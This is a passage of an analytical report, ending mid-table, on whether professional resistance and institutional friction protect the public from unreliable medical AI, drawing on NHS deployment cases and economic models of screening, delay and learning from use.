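# Whether professional resistance to adoption makes high-stakes AI safer

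## The claim that slow adoption protects the public

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies often take years to adopt a new tool, partly because of the professionals who work there. Some observers see a benefit in this delay when the tool is artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems make errors that their developers did not foresee, and a doctor or judge who is slow to rely on them may unintentionally shield the public from those errors. Other observers see mainly harm to patients who go without a tool that works. Most of the evidence on who is right comes from medicine.

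### One program, five hospitals

From April 2022, five National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England and Wales tried to install HealthVCF, an AI program made by Nanox AI. It looks for collapsed vertebrae on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It flags vertebrae that have lost more than a quarter of their height, and a clinician then confirms or rejects the finding. The program already carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in Europe. Audits showed that about half of the vertebral fractures on routine CT scans went unreported.

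Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* that four of the five hospitals got the program running. Those four took 5 to 13 months to approve its use of patient data, and another 7 to 13 months to analyse a first scan. The fifth, a large teaching hospital called hospital D in the paper, did not get it running, although its lead clinician was the only one of the five who had introduced AI before. The hospital's information governance team, which approves uses of patient data, spent a year corresponding about where clinical service ended and research began. Once that was resolved, the team raised concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other hospital had raised, and it was unclear when the IT work would happen. The hospital and the project agreed to end their collaboration.

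According to this account, nobody at hospital D objected that the program was inaccurate. But the account comes from the people who were trying to install the program, two of whom work for Nanox AI, so it may omit doubts that the hospital never put in writing.

A gatekeeper is anyone who must consent before a tool can be used, and a hospital has many. A larger programme faced the same gatekeepers. In 2023 NHS England offered £21 million to 66 hospital trusts for AI that helps to read chest X-rays and CT scans. It expected the first tools to be in use that December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) found in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* that 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools by June 2025.

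| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | What happened in the two NHS projects |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Permission to market the tool | Chest-AI suppliers had to show that they met the device regulator's requirements before they could bid |
| Purchasing committee | The contract | Panels weighed four to nine bids each, and some members doubted that they could tell the bids apart |
| IT and data-protection staff | Access to scans and servers | At two of the fracture project's hospitals, IT staff took four and six months to answer the first set-up request |
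| Insurer or indemnity body | Cover if a patient sues | One hospital raised clinical liability, and the project team entered the study on an indemnity risk register |
| Lawyers | Agreement to the contract | Losing bidders disputed the chest programme's decisions, some of them with legal challenges |
| Clinicians | Actual use | Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable for a missed condition |

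Few of these gatekeepers asked whether the tool works. In the fracture project, only two hospitals required a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which describe how a product might hurt patients and what the hospital will do about it. Hospital D required neither document. The two hospitals that did require them later installed the program.

### Resistance and friction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish adoption from diffusion. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a tool, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads through a profession or an economy.

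This report also uses two terms for what slows either of them. Professional resistance means refusal, delay, overriding or organised opposition by the practitioners whose work a tool would change. Institutional friction means everything that slows adoption in an organisation, including professional resistance, purchasing, regulation, liability, payment and the work of connecting new software to old. Hospital D had heavy friction but little sign of resistance, since a clinician there was leading the project.

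Physicians directly resisted a proposal in New York. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said that AI could read mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. State regulations prevented this, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told the publication that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The union Doctors Council (2026) replied that it embraces technology that helps physicians "so long as they strengthen, not replace" their expertise. The union made no claim in its statement about the software's accuracy.

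Katz proposed autonomous AI, at least for every mammogram that the software classified as normal. Autonomous AI acts or reports without a professional's review. The English chest programme used assistive AI, whose output a professional reviews. Radiologists there had to finish their own reading before looking at the software's.

People often claim that both resistance and friction protect the public, but this is much more plausible for some kinds of friction than for others. A radiologist who declines to use a program may have seen it fail, but a contractor who won't start work until a £20,000 fee is paid, as happened at one of the five fracture hospitals, knows nothing about the program's errors. Adoption can also be slow for reasons other than resistance or friction. The first explanation in *Lizka's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong about why automation might be slow in some area,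 is that today's systems may be unable to do the task. In that case, caution isn't the reason a clinic has no such system.

### Three readings of the claim

In its most favourable form, the claim is that friction stops unreliable tools more often than reliable ones. This can be measured by selectivity, which is the chance that a reliable tool is accepted divided by the chance that an unreliable one is. If a hospital accepts 60 of every 100 reliable tools and 20 of every 100 unreliable ones, its selectivity is 60/20, or 3. If it accepts 20 of every 100 of each, its selectivity is 1. Patients then encounter fewer unreliable tools, but they lose the same proportion of reliable ones, and an accepted tool is no more likely to be reliable than one picked at random from those considered.

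This reading would need evidence that refused tools perform worse than accepted ones when tested on the same cases. At the bedside, clinicians would have to override wrong advice more often than right advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, makes this less likely. A hospital can judge a tool better through local validation, testing it on the hospital's own patients before or during use. Sites in the chest programme did some of this, running the software on old images and then in a "shadow mode" before it went live.

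Filtering out serious mistakes need not be slow, and slow adoption does not guarantee it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) looks at how older fields dealt with serious mistakes and finds a pharmacist between the prescription and the patient, and a named captain between the checklist and take-off. Each field relied on a person with something to lose at a defined point in the process, not on slower production. The paper acknowledges that these people also fail, and that peer reviewers have let fraud through. Some institutions are now deliberately adding such checks. The American College of Radiology plans to accredit facilities for how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, as Jeffries (2026) reported in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* applies the term "beneficial friction" only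 to speed bumps added intentionally. The claim that slow adoption protects the public goes further, because it attributes safety to friction that nobody designed for that purpose.

Friction could also protect people by buying time. Even if it delays good and bad tools alike, their faults could come to light during the wait. Much depends on whether a tool's harms can be discovered over time without wide use (learning by waiting) or only through use (learning by doing). The fracture project has a small example of learning by doing. When one hospital connected its image archive to the program, the system sent more than 100 copies of the same scan for each eligible patient and flooded the workstation with repeat alerts. Five months of data-protection review had not revealed this, and no further review would have. Twelve weeks of troubleshooting did not find the cause, and Nanox had to write a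 patch that blocked the duplicates.

If delay helps, late adopters should benefit from what early adopters discover. They should more often avoid medical reversals, in which a later and better trial finds that a common practice is harmful or no better than what it replaced. They should also less often need to abandon a practice already in use, a process called de-adoption, which can itself be slow. In interviews for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), eight participants described inertia in their organisations, and the researchers concluded that it served as "a risk management strategy", fed by slow governance and memories of earlier digital failures. That describes a motive, or perhaps a justification after the fact, but the interviews did not test whether the organisations avoided any harm.

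The least favourable view of professional resistance is that it delays adoption without making anyone safer. Christian Wernz, a data scientist at the American health system Sentara Health, takes this view in *Healthcare’s Slow AI Adoption and Safety Mindset Are Costing Lives*: "We are causing harm by standing still." Evidence for it would show that refused tools perform as well as accepted ones, that nobody learns anything during the waiting periods, and that the people who went without the tools were measurably harmed. Many fractures go unreported at Hospital D, which seems to fit this view, but flagging a fracture helps a patient only if treatment follows, and the study did not measure that.

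All of this assumes that adoption is slow. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* describes an American health system "flooded" with AI tools, many of which need no trial showing impact or accuracy. If that is right, friction is strong for some products and nearly absent for others, and the competing interpretations of it have to be compared separately at each checkpoint.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

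Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed account of why AI should spread slowly in high-stakes work. They first distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from the adoption and diffusion that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a rapid advance in methods need not lead to a rapid increase in use.

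For consequential tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list they had compiled with colleagues of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, including predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation.

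They see safety as a major reason for slow adoption. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will meet in use. They compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took two decades to go through a similar loop of practice and improvement because each round on real roads could go only slightly further than the last. Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, often enforces these limits. They therefore predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", and that diffusion across the economy as a whole will take decades. They also say that more empirical work on the lag and its causes would help.

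Safety explains only part of the slowness they describe. Their main historical example is a delay that made nobody safer. Factory electrification brought little productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In slides posted by the World Bank, Narayanan lists safety as one speed limit alongside learning curves, organisational change, and laws and norms.

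Most of this is description and forecast. The essay comes closest to claiming that slow adoption filters out unsafe systems when it discusses fears of a powerful AI that takes its orders too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a system would fail early because organisations demand good behaviour in minor tasks before they hand over major ones. They call this "not a lucky accident" but part of how organisations adopt technology. As support, they cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, the company with the strongest safety culture, pulled ahead while Cruise and Uber's unit fell behind. That example covers only a handful of firms, in an industry where a crash is easy to trace to its cause. The essay names social media as a field where harm is hard to attribute and the market did not reward safety. It also illustrates the difficulty of testing with a sepsis-prediction tool from the software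 company Epic, which hospitals were already using when outside researchers showed how many cases it missed.

In the essay's policy discussion, Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as a problem. They write of "roadblocks" to diffusion and warn that an over-cautious government may lose its legitimacy. They also call regulation versus diffusion a "false tradeoff", because clear rules can speed adoption, as they did for small drones. Kapoor's later work on the legal profession, discussed on a Lawfare podcast, similarly treats guild regulations as a reason clients may not see large savings from AI.

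### What the inference to safety needs

*AI as Normal Technology* therefore does not establish that slow adoption makes AI safer. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, puts the gap in a sentence: slowness of adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". Its target is the comparison of AI with electricity, but the remark applies here as well. Getting from slow to safe takes further premises:

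- Gatekeepers can tell reliable tools from unreliable ones, or follow rules that do it for them.
- Failing that, faults come to light during the delay, and the news reaches those who are still waiting in time for someone to mend or drop the tool.
- The harm that bad tools would have done in the meantime outweighs the good that useful ones would have done.
- Friction actually holds a tool back, and does not merely push its use to places with fewer checks.

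*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, notes that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules might adopt AI first and out-compete more careful adopters. It summarizes their essay as one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will resist the temptation to drop human supervision. If the safety of slow adoption rests partly on that choice, that safety can be lost when the people choosing come under pressure.

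### A field devoted to shortening the delay

Implementation science, which studies how evidence-based practices come into routine use and why they often do not, treats this delay as a problem to solve. *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026) applies the field to AI in medical imaging and cites the usual figure of 17 years from evidence to practice as the gap to close. Researchers measure adoption, fidelity (whether staff use a practice as intended), penetration (how far it becomes part of a service) and sustainability. Typical remedies include training, reminders and local champions. A hospital that declines a tool counts as a failure on these measures, even though it may be a success on the filter reading.

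The conflict is smaller than it looks, because implementation research studies how to get people to use practices that already work. Much imaging AI has not yet been shown to help patients. Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues themselves write that the overwhelming majority of studies stop at proofs of concept or tests on past data, and they favour hybrid trials, which examine effectiveness and uptake together. Vijjhalwar and colleagues, who also draw on implementation science, want hospitals to agree on their paperwork early and settle queries in meetings instead of by email, which would shorten the wait. They would also make shadow testing mandatory before any program goes live, which would add a step.

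## Formal models of screening and waiting

Economists have modelled both ways friction might protect people, by screening out bad tools and by allowing time for faults to appear. Their models mostly concern firms, bureaucracies and regulators rather than doctors or judges, but the same arithmetic applies. It gives a rough idea of how well gatekeepers must choose, or how much people must learn during a delay, before slow adoption does any good.

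### Gatekeepers in a row

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each bureau in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several firms can take up a project, even if another has refused it. Sah and Stiglitz found that a hierarchy accepts a smaller share of both bad and good projects, wherever one draws the line between them. Adding gates therefore always reduces the number of bad tools in use, but whether it raises the proportion of good ones depends on the gatekeepers.

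A hospital that buys AI works much like a hierarchy. Suppose vendors offer it 100 tools, 40 of them reliable, and three gatekeepers must all approve a tool before anyone uses it. The first three rows of the table assume that the gatekeepers judge independently and equally well. The other rows change the arrangement.

| Gatekeepers | Reliable tools adopted (of 40) | Unreliable tools adopted (of 60) | Share of adopted tools that are reliable |
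|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 90% of reliable and 50% of unreliable tools | 29.2 | 7.5 | 80% |
| Each passes 60% of both | 8.6 | 13.0 | 40% |
| Each passes 50% of reliable and 60% of unreliable tools | 5.0 | 13.0 | 28% |
| One passes 90% and 50%, the other two pass 60% of both | 13.0 | 10.8 | 55% |
| One passes 90% and 50%, the other two repeat that verdict | 36.0 | 30.0 | 55% |
| Each would pass 90% and 50%, but any one of them can let a tool in | 40.0 | 52.5 | 43% |

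In the first row, the gatekeepers filter. Each has a selectivity of 90/50, or 1.8. Because the three judge independently, their selectivities multiply to give a combined selectivity of about 5.8. This raises the odds that a tool is reliable from 40:60 for the tools on offer to nearly 4:1 for the tools in use. But the hospital also turns away 11 reliable tools.

In the second row, selectivity is 1, so the gatekeepers only reduce volume. In the third row, they select worse than chance would. This could happen if professionals object most strongly to the tools that work best, for example because those tools most threaten their incomes.

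The fourth row is probably closest to the hospitals in the NHS fracture project. One gatekeeper checks whether the tool works, while the others decide on data protection or indemnity, which are unrelated to accuracy. The share of approved tools that are reliable is the same as with the first gatekeeper alone, but the hospital gets 13 reliable tools instead of 36. In the fifth row, the second and third approvals add no information, because a purchasing panel and a head of department both defer to the first gatekeeper or because all three rely on the same accuracy study from the manufacturer.

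The last row shows a polyarchy, in which a tool the committee refuses can still get in if a department buys it from its own budget or a doctor opens it on a phone. The strictness of any single gate therefore matters little. Almost every reliable tool gets in, and so do seven in eight unreliable ones.

### How much screening is worth having

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) asked how many levels of approval an organisation should have. The answer depends on the mix of good and bad projects on offer, the gain from a good one, the loss from a bad one, and the cost of evaluating them. An organisation should have more levels when the mix is worse and fewer when evaluation is expensive.

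This example uses the gatekeepers from the first row, ignores evaluation costs, and assumes that each reliable tool does one unit of good and each unreliable tool one unit of harm. Adopting every tool gives a total of −20. One gatekeeper raises the total to 6, two to 17.4, three to 21.7 and four to 22.5. A fifth lowers it to 21.7 by blocking more good than harm. If an unreliable tool did five times as much harm as a reliable one does good, the best number of gatekeepers would be seven. High stakes therefore justify more checks, as long as the gatekeepers can tell reliable tools from unreliable ones.

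Three gates that each pass 60% of tools, whether reliable or not, cut the total loss from 20 to 4.3, but a flat ban would cut it to zero. If 60 of the 100 tools had been reliable, the same gates would have reduced a gain of 20 to 4.3. In this arithmetic, indiscriminate friction is never the best policy, because refusing every tool is better when the average tool does harm and admitting every tool is better when it does good.

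But a gatekeeper need not be especially perceptive to filter, because raising the threshold for approval increases selectivity even without better information. Sah and Stiglitz also describe an evaluator who sees a noisy signal of a project's value and approves the project if the signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is a test score, scores in each group follow a bell curve, and reliable tools score on average one standard deviation above unreliable ones. A gatekeeper who sets the threshold at the average score of the unreliable tools passes 84% of the reliable tools and 50% of the unreliable ones, a selectivity of 1.7. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers those rates to 50% and 16%, a selectivity of about 3.2. Raising it by another lowers them to 16% and 2.3%, a selectivity of 7.

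The best theoretical argument for professionals who resist adoption is that a doctor who demands stronger evidence than other doctors will, on average, end up with better tools, though without most of the good ones. This holds only if the signal the doctor relies on is related to reliability. If the doctor is reacting to the look of the software or to the word "AI", more resistance will not lead to better tools.

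Sah and Stiglitz make assumptions that may not hold in hospitals. They assume each evaluator is more likely to pass a good project than a bad one, which is the point in dispute here. They also assume evaluators share one aim and differ only in what they see, whereas an insurer, a data-protection officer and a radiologist want different things. Their 1988 paper treats delay as a drawback, and nobody in the model learns anything by waiting. A hierarchy takes longest to decide because its members review a project one after another, and the wait lowers the value of whatever they accept.

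### If harms show with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that waiting provides information. In its model, an economy can switch sector by sector from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have seriously damaging uses. If it does, the "disaster" strikes at an unknown date, and some of the sectors already using the technology then can't switch back.

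In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous. In their example, that chance starts at 20%, and the danger, if it exists, takes an average of 20 years to appear. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster happens now, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the damage from being stuck. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage meet this condition first. Adoption is therefore gradual, and under fairly weak conditions it starts slowly and speeds up later.

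The illustration assumes that damages run from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because in this model a more capable technology also does more damage, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. This result holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth brings adoption forward.

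These figures shouldn't be applied to hospitals, because the illustration starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one. In the slower-growth case, the adoption rule keeps every sector on the old technology for roughly the first 18 years, by which time the new one is only about 11% better. A program that finds fractures which half of all reports miss would have a large advantage from the start, so the same rule would favour using it much sooner.

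How society learns about the danger matters more for this report. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger comes to light at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They do so for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, where a few offenders are enough to show what the technology can do, but less so for a fault like the one in the fracture project, which appeared only when a hospital connected its own image archive. Acemoglu and Lensman list learning through early adoption as a subject for future work.

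In their model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the uses most dangerous to the public can be the safest for the firm. A tax at the same rate in every sector delays adoption but can't change that order. A "regulatory sandbox" can change it by letting low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and barring high-damage ones until a set date. Professional resistance that is strong in medicine and the courts but weak in, say, marketing roughly follows this pattern, although nobody planned it. The comparison is limited because the main results assume that the technology is equally useful in every sector. In medicine, AI may be both more dangerous and more useful than elsewhere, which would make the case for delaying it weaker than the danger alone suggests.

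### If harms show only with use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people find out about a harm only by using the technology. This removes much of the case for delay, because adopting early brings both the benefits and knowledge of any harm sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the result: "the precautionary argument is turned on its head".

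Gans's 2024 conference draft sets out the mathematics of the model, which has two periods. A planner chooses what share x of possible users adopt in the first period. Adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is x, which ranges from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. The planner values the second period at δ times the first. Let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9.

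Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the expected damage, that is, if μ is below b/d, or 0.25. Now suppose that the planner can learn from use and can withdraw the technology. Full adoption yields b − μd in the first period. In the second period the planner keeps the technology if it has proved safe, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise drops it. The total is

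b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

which is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With these numbers that is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At a 30% chance of harm, for instance, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the second gains 0.63. It pays to accept an expected loss in the first period because of what that period will teach.

If users can't go back, the calculation changes. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.2, low enough that adoption would be worthwhile even without learning. The more people adopt in the first period, the likelier they are to discover a harm, but the fewer remain whom the discovery can still protect. The total expected value is

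(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) in the last term expresses the trade-off: a warning is worth most when half the users have adopted and half are still waiting. The whole expression peaks at x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)), which here is about 69%. (The conference draft prints different formulas for this level and for the 0.39 threshold. They would give 94% and 0.61, but they don't follow from the payoffs that the draft itself states.)

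A planner who is optimistic about an irreversible technology should therefore hold back a little, while a mildly pessimistic planner should hold back less than the odds alone would justify. At a 26% chance of harm, adoption without learning would have a negative expected value, but a launch to about 47% of users has an expected value of 0.12 because the results may justify extending the technology to everyone else.

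The argument for delay depends heavily on whether a hospital can reverse its decision to adopt AI. A hospital can cancel a software licence, but it can't easily rehire radiologists it has let go or restore a skill that its staff have stopped practising. Assistive AI leaves the professional in place, so it is probably closer to Gans's reversible case than autonomous AI is. If so, the argument for delay is weakest for the tools that hospitals mostly buy now.

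Gans's model probably understates what limited use can reveal about a tool's harms and overstates what wide use can reveal. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises in proportion to adoption, so a launch to 5% of users has only a 5% chance of exposing it. But the number of cases that somebody checks matters more than the share of the profession involved. If a program makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 scans, 3,000 checked scans have a 95% chance of containing at least one such error, and a few hospitals could supply that many in weeks. Gans also assumes that wide use reveals a harm with certainty, but this requires someone to compare the tool's output with what happened to the patients, as outside researchers did with Epic's sepsis tool.

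Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a middle course in which developers test an algorithm on a limited scale before release. They propose that the regulator first choose between releasing the algorithm immediately and testing it in a sandbox. If it is tested, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

### When a delay pays for itself

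Gans also analyzes the case Acemoglu and Lensman assume, and calls it "lab learning". In this case, someone discovers an existing harm during the first period with probability λ, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. This directly tests the idea that friction helps by buying time.

Keep the same numbers, with a 20% chance of harm and no way back. Adopting fully at once is worth (1 + δ)(b − μd), or 0.38. Waiting one period gives up the first period's expected net benefit, b − μd. In exchange, it averts the second period's net damage if there is a harm and the wait exposes it, which is worth δμλ(d − b). Waiting is better when

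λ > (b − μd)/(δμ(d − b))

and that comes to 0.2/0.54, or about 37%.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once | 0.38 |
| Launch to 69% of users and learn from use | 0.43 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0.18 |
| Wait, with a 37% chance of discovering an existing harm | 0.38 |
| Wait, with a 60% chance | 0.50 |
| Wait, with certain discovery | 0.72 |

For the same length of delay, the technology loses more than half its value if nobody learns anything, but nearly doubles in value if the delay is certain to expose a harm. If a partial launch is possible and instructive, waiting must be worth more than 0.43, rather than 0.38, to be the better choice. This requires about a 47% chance of discovering the harm.

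Waiting is even harder to justify if adopters can reverse their decision. It is then better than immediate adoption only if the expected damage exceeds the benefit before the wait begins, which in this example requires a chance of harm above 25%. Even at 30%, waiting would need about a 75% chance of revealing a harm that exists.

These percentages are not estimates for medicine, because the inputs are invented. The inequality is useful for identifying what to look for. Delay becomes more valuable as harm becomes more likely, more severe and harder to undo, and less valuable as the expected benefit grows. All of the gains from delay are multiplied by λ, so a severe harm that nobody is looking for adds nothing to the case for waiting, even though advocates of slow adoption tend to talk about severity.

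It is unclear what would generate λ in a hospital queue, since Hospital D's year of correspondence in the fracture project could not have uncovered a fault in the software. Gans argues more generally that testing outside real use works when the thing studied behaves the same way once people adopt it, as with drugs or building materials, and works less well when the harm arises from how people respond to the technology. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how many fractures a program misses, but they will struggle to measure there whether radiologists look less carefully after relying on it for two years.

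Other hospitals are the more promising source of evidence. A hospital that waits can learn from one that has already adopted, provided that the first one checks its results and publishes them. Gans's model leaves this out because its planner decides for everyone at once, but it matters a good deal for the claim that resistance protects the public. Uneven resistance can help, because reluctant hospitals benefit from the evidence that eager adopters produce. It is sensible for a hospital to prefer going second, but if all hospitals are equally reluctant, none produces the evidence the others are waiting for, and the health system learns very little.

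Friction also imposes the same delay on tools that need very different delays. Suppose adoption is irreversible and a one-period delay has a 50% chance of exposing an existing harm. For a tool with a 20% chance of being harmful, the delay raises expected value from 0.38 to 0.45. For a tool with a 5% chance, it lowers expected value from 1.52 to 0.79, a loss about ten times the gain on the riskier tool.

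That comparison is favorable to immediate adoption in one respect, because it assumes that hospitals would decide well without the delay. If they would have bought a tool with a 40% chance of being harmful, perhaps because of a good sales pitch, immediate adoption would have an expected loss of 1.14, and the same delay would reduce that loss to zero. Delay helps most when hospitals would otherwise buy carelessly. How often they would do so is an empirical question that the models don't address.

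### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down later. The firm learns more as the scale grows and as time passes, and the two sources can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used the technology for long enough. A regulator also watches, but never knows more than the firm.

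In the model, the firm gets more than its share of the benefit if the technology turns out well, or bears less than its share of the harm if it turns out badly. It is therefore more eager to go ahead than the public would be on the same evidence. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows, or exactly how eager the firm is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". In each period the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose itself, given its own information and the fact that the technology can't be scaled back. The firm may choose any scale up to that cap. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the cap.

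Their first theorem is that no scheme of taxes, subsidies or caps in the class they consider gives society a better worst case than the cap, across everything the firm might know and every degree of keenness the model allows. If the firm knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than to steer the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap always delivers at least as much. A firm that chooses to stay below the cap must have a reason, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits. Because the firm is keener than the public, any reason strong enough to slow it down also makes the slowdown good for the public.

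A second theorem, for a technology with a finite number of levels, shows that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would not later want to replace with a better one. This matters because if firms expect the regulator to give way, they will act on that expectation.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why the limit has to be hard. Under a simple tax on development, a firm may go through a long stretch without accidents and become just optimistic enough at each step to continue, even though the public would prefer to stop on the same evidence. In the worst case, the resulting losses are unbounded. Something similar could happen on a hospital ward, where a few months without incident persuade staff to trust a program whose rare errors haven't come up yet.

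The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a policy chosen on that basis may hold back a firm with good private reasons to think its technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo also acknowledge that their theorems do not establish where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They add that a slower pace can allow time for safety research or new laws as well as for learning, and they show that their results still hold when the model includes these benefits.

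The friction in the NHS projects looks badly designed for safety compared with such a cap, which rises after good news and stops rising after bad news. A data-protection review takes as long for a program with three successful trials as for one with none, and IT staff who need six months to answer a request don't answer sooner when a new study is published.

Hospital friction also comes at the wrong stage. The theorems depend on the firm being free to experiment below the cap, because a firm that meets resistance at every cautious step will take fewer such steps and learn less. In hospitals, friction is heaviest before the first scan. Once the contract is signed and the servers are connected, going from 100 scans to 100,000 meets almost no further resistance. This discourages small trials, which are the least harmful way to find faults, and does little to limit the scale at which an undiscovered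 fault could do damage.

Professional resistance might respond to new evidence faster than other institutional friction does. A radiologist can read about a failure and override the program the next day. A clinician who relies on a tool for easy cases first, and for harder ones as it proves reliable, is applying something like an adaptive cap, and a regulator can do the same for a whole market through staged approval. But the proof that going slower than the cap is harmless relies on the decision maker being more eager than the public. Professionals who resist a tool may be less eager than their patients would be with the same evidence. The model gives no reason to think that the public benefits when these professionals hold back, and a cap can't correct underuse, because it only limits how much people use a tool.

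## Why professionals resist, and whether their reasons track reliability

Whether resistance protects patients depends largely on why professionals resist. A nurse who ignores an alarm that has been wrong all week is responding to evidence that it is unreliable. A specialist who opposes a program because it would halve the department's income may not know whether the program works, or may oppose it despite knowing that it works very well.

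| Motive | What prompts it | Does it depend on the tool's reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experience | The tool missed something or gave wrong advice | Yes, although a few memorable cases can mislead |
| Poor fit with local patients | Results fall short of the developer's tests | Yes, at that site |
| False alarms | Staff chase alerts that turn out to be nothing | Yes |
| Workload | The tool adds typing or checking | Partly: bad tools make work, but so do accurate ones that don't suit the routine |
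| Fear of liability | Following the tool would mean departing from usual practice | Only loosely |
| Status and autonomy | A machine or another profession takes over a decision | No |
| Income | The tool replaces paid work | Often in reverse, because a tool must work well to replace anyone |

Most professionals have several of these motives at once. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports in its research review that people in high-responsibility jobs, such as judges and air traffic controllers, worry about both AI's reliability and its effect on their skills and responsibilities.

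Objections unrelated to performance, such as those raised in data-protection and indemnity checks, leave selectivity unchanged, but objections about income can lower it. Suppose a department's clinicians, judging on performance alone, would accept 80% of reliable tools and 30% of unreliable ones, a selectivity of about 2.7. If worries about income then lead them to reject 70% of the reliable tools they would have accepted but only 40% of the unreliable ones, because the better tools threaten more paid work, the department accepts 24% of reliable tools and 18% of unreliable ones, and selectivity falls to 1.3.

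### When better AI turns supporters into opponents

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model how the income motive could work. Their "providers" are professionals who earn a fee for each report, such as radiologists, and the practices that bill for them. AI can help with parts of a report, such as measurements, which saves the provider time and leaves the fee intact. More capable AI can write the whole report, and then the fee disappears. The provider's gain per case is

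s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ)

Here q is the AI's capability relative to the difficulty of a typical report. Difficulty follows a bell curve, and Φ(q) is the share of reports easy enough for the AI to help with. The saving per case approaches b as that share approaches 100%. The losses depend on θ, the provider's profit on a report, and e, the number of reports per case that AI can eventually replace. AI needs δ more capability to write a report alone than to help with it, so the savings come before the losses.

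In their illustration, a report's fee is 1 and half of it is profit (θ = 1/2), with b = 1/4, e = 1 and δ = 1. The gain peaks at q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ, or about −0.19, where a small improvement in AI adds as much in savings as it takes away in fees. The gain then shrinks and turns negative near q = 0.69. It eventually turns negative whenever θe is larger than b, meaning that the profit on all the replaceable reports exceeds the full savings.

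| AI capability (q) | Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can write alone | Provider gain per case | Share of cases patients would want switched to AI | Share switched under provider influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | +0.05 | 44% | 48% |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0 | 47% | 47% |
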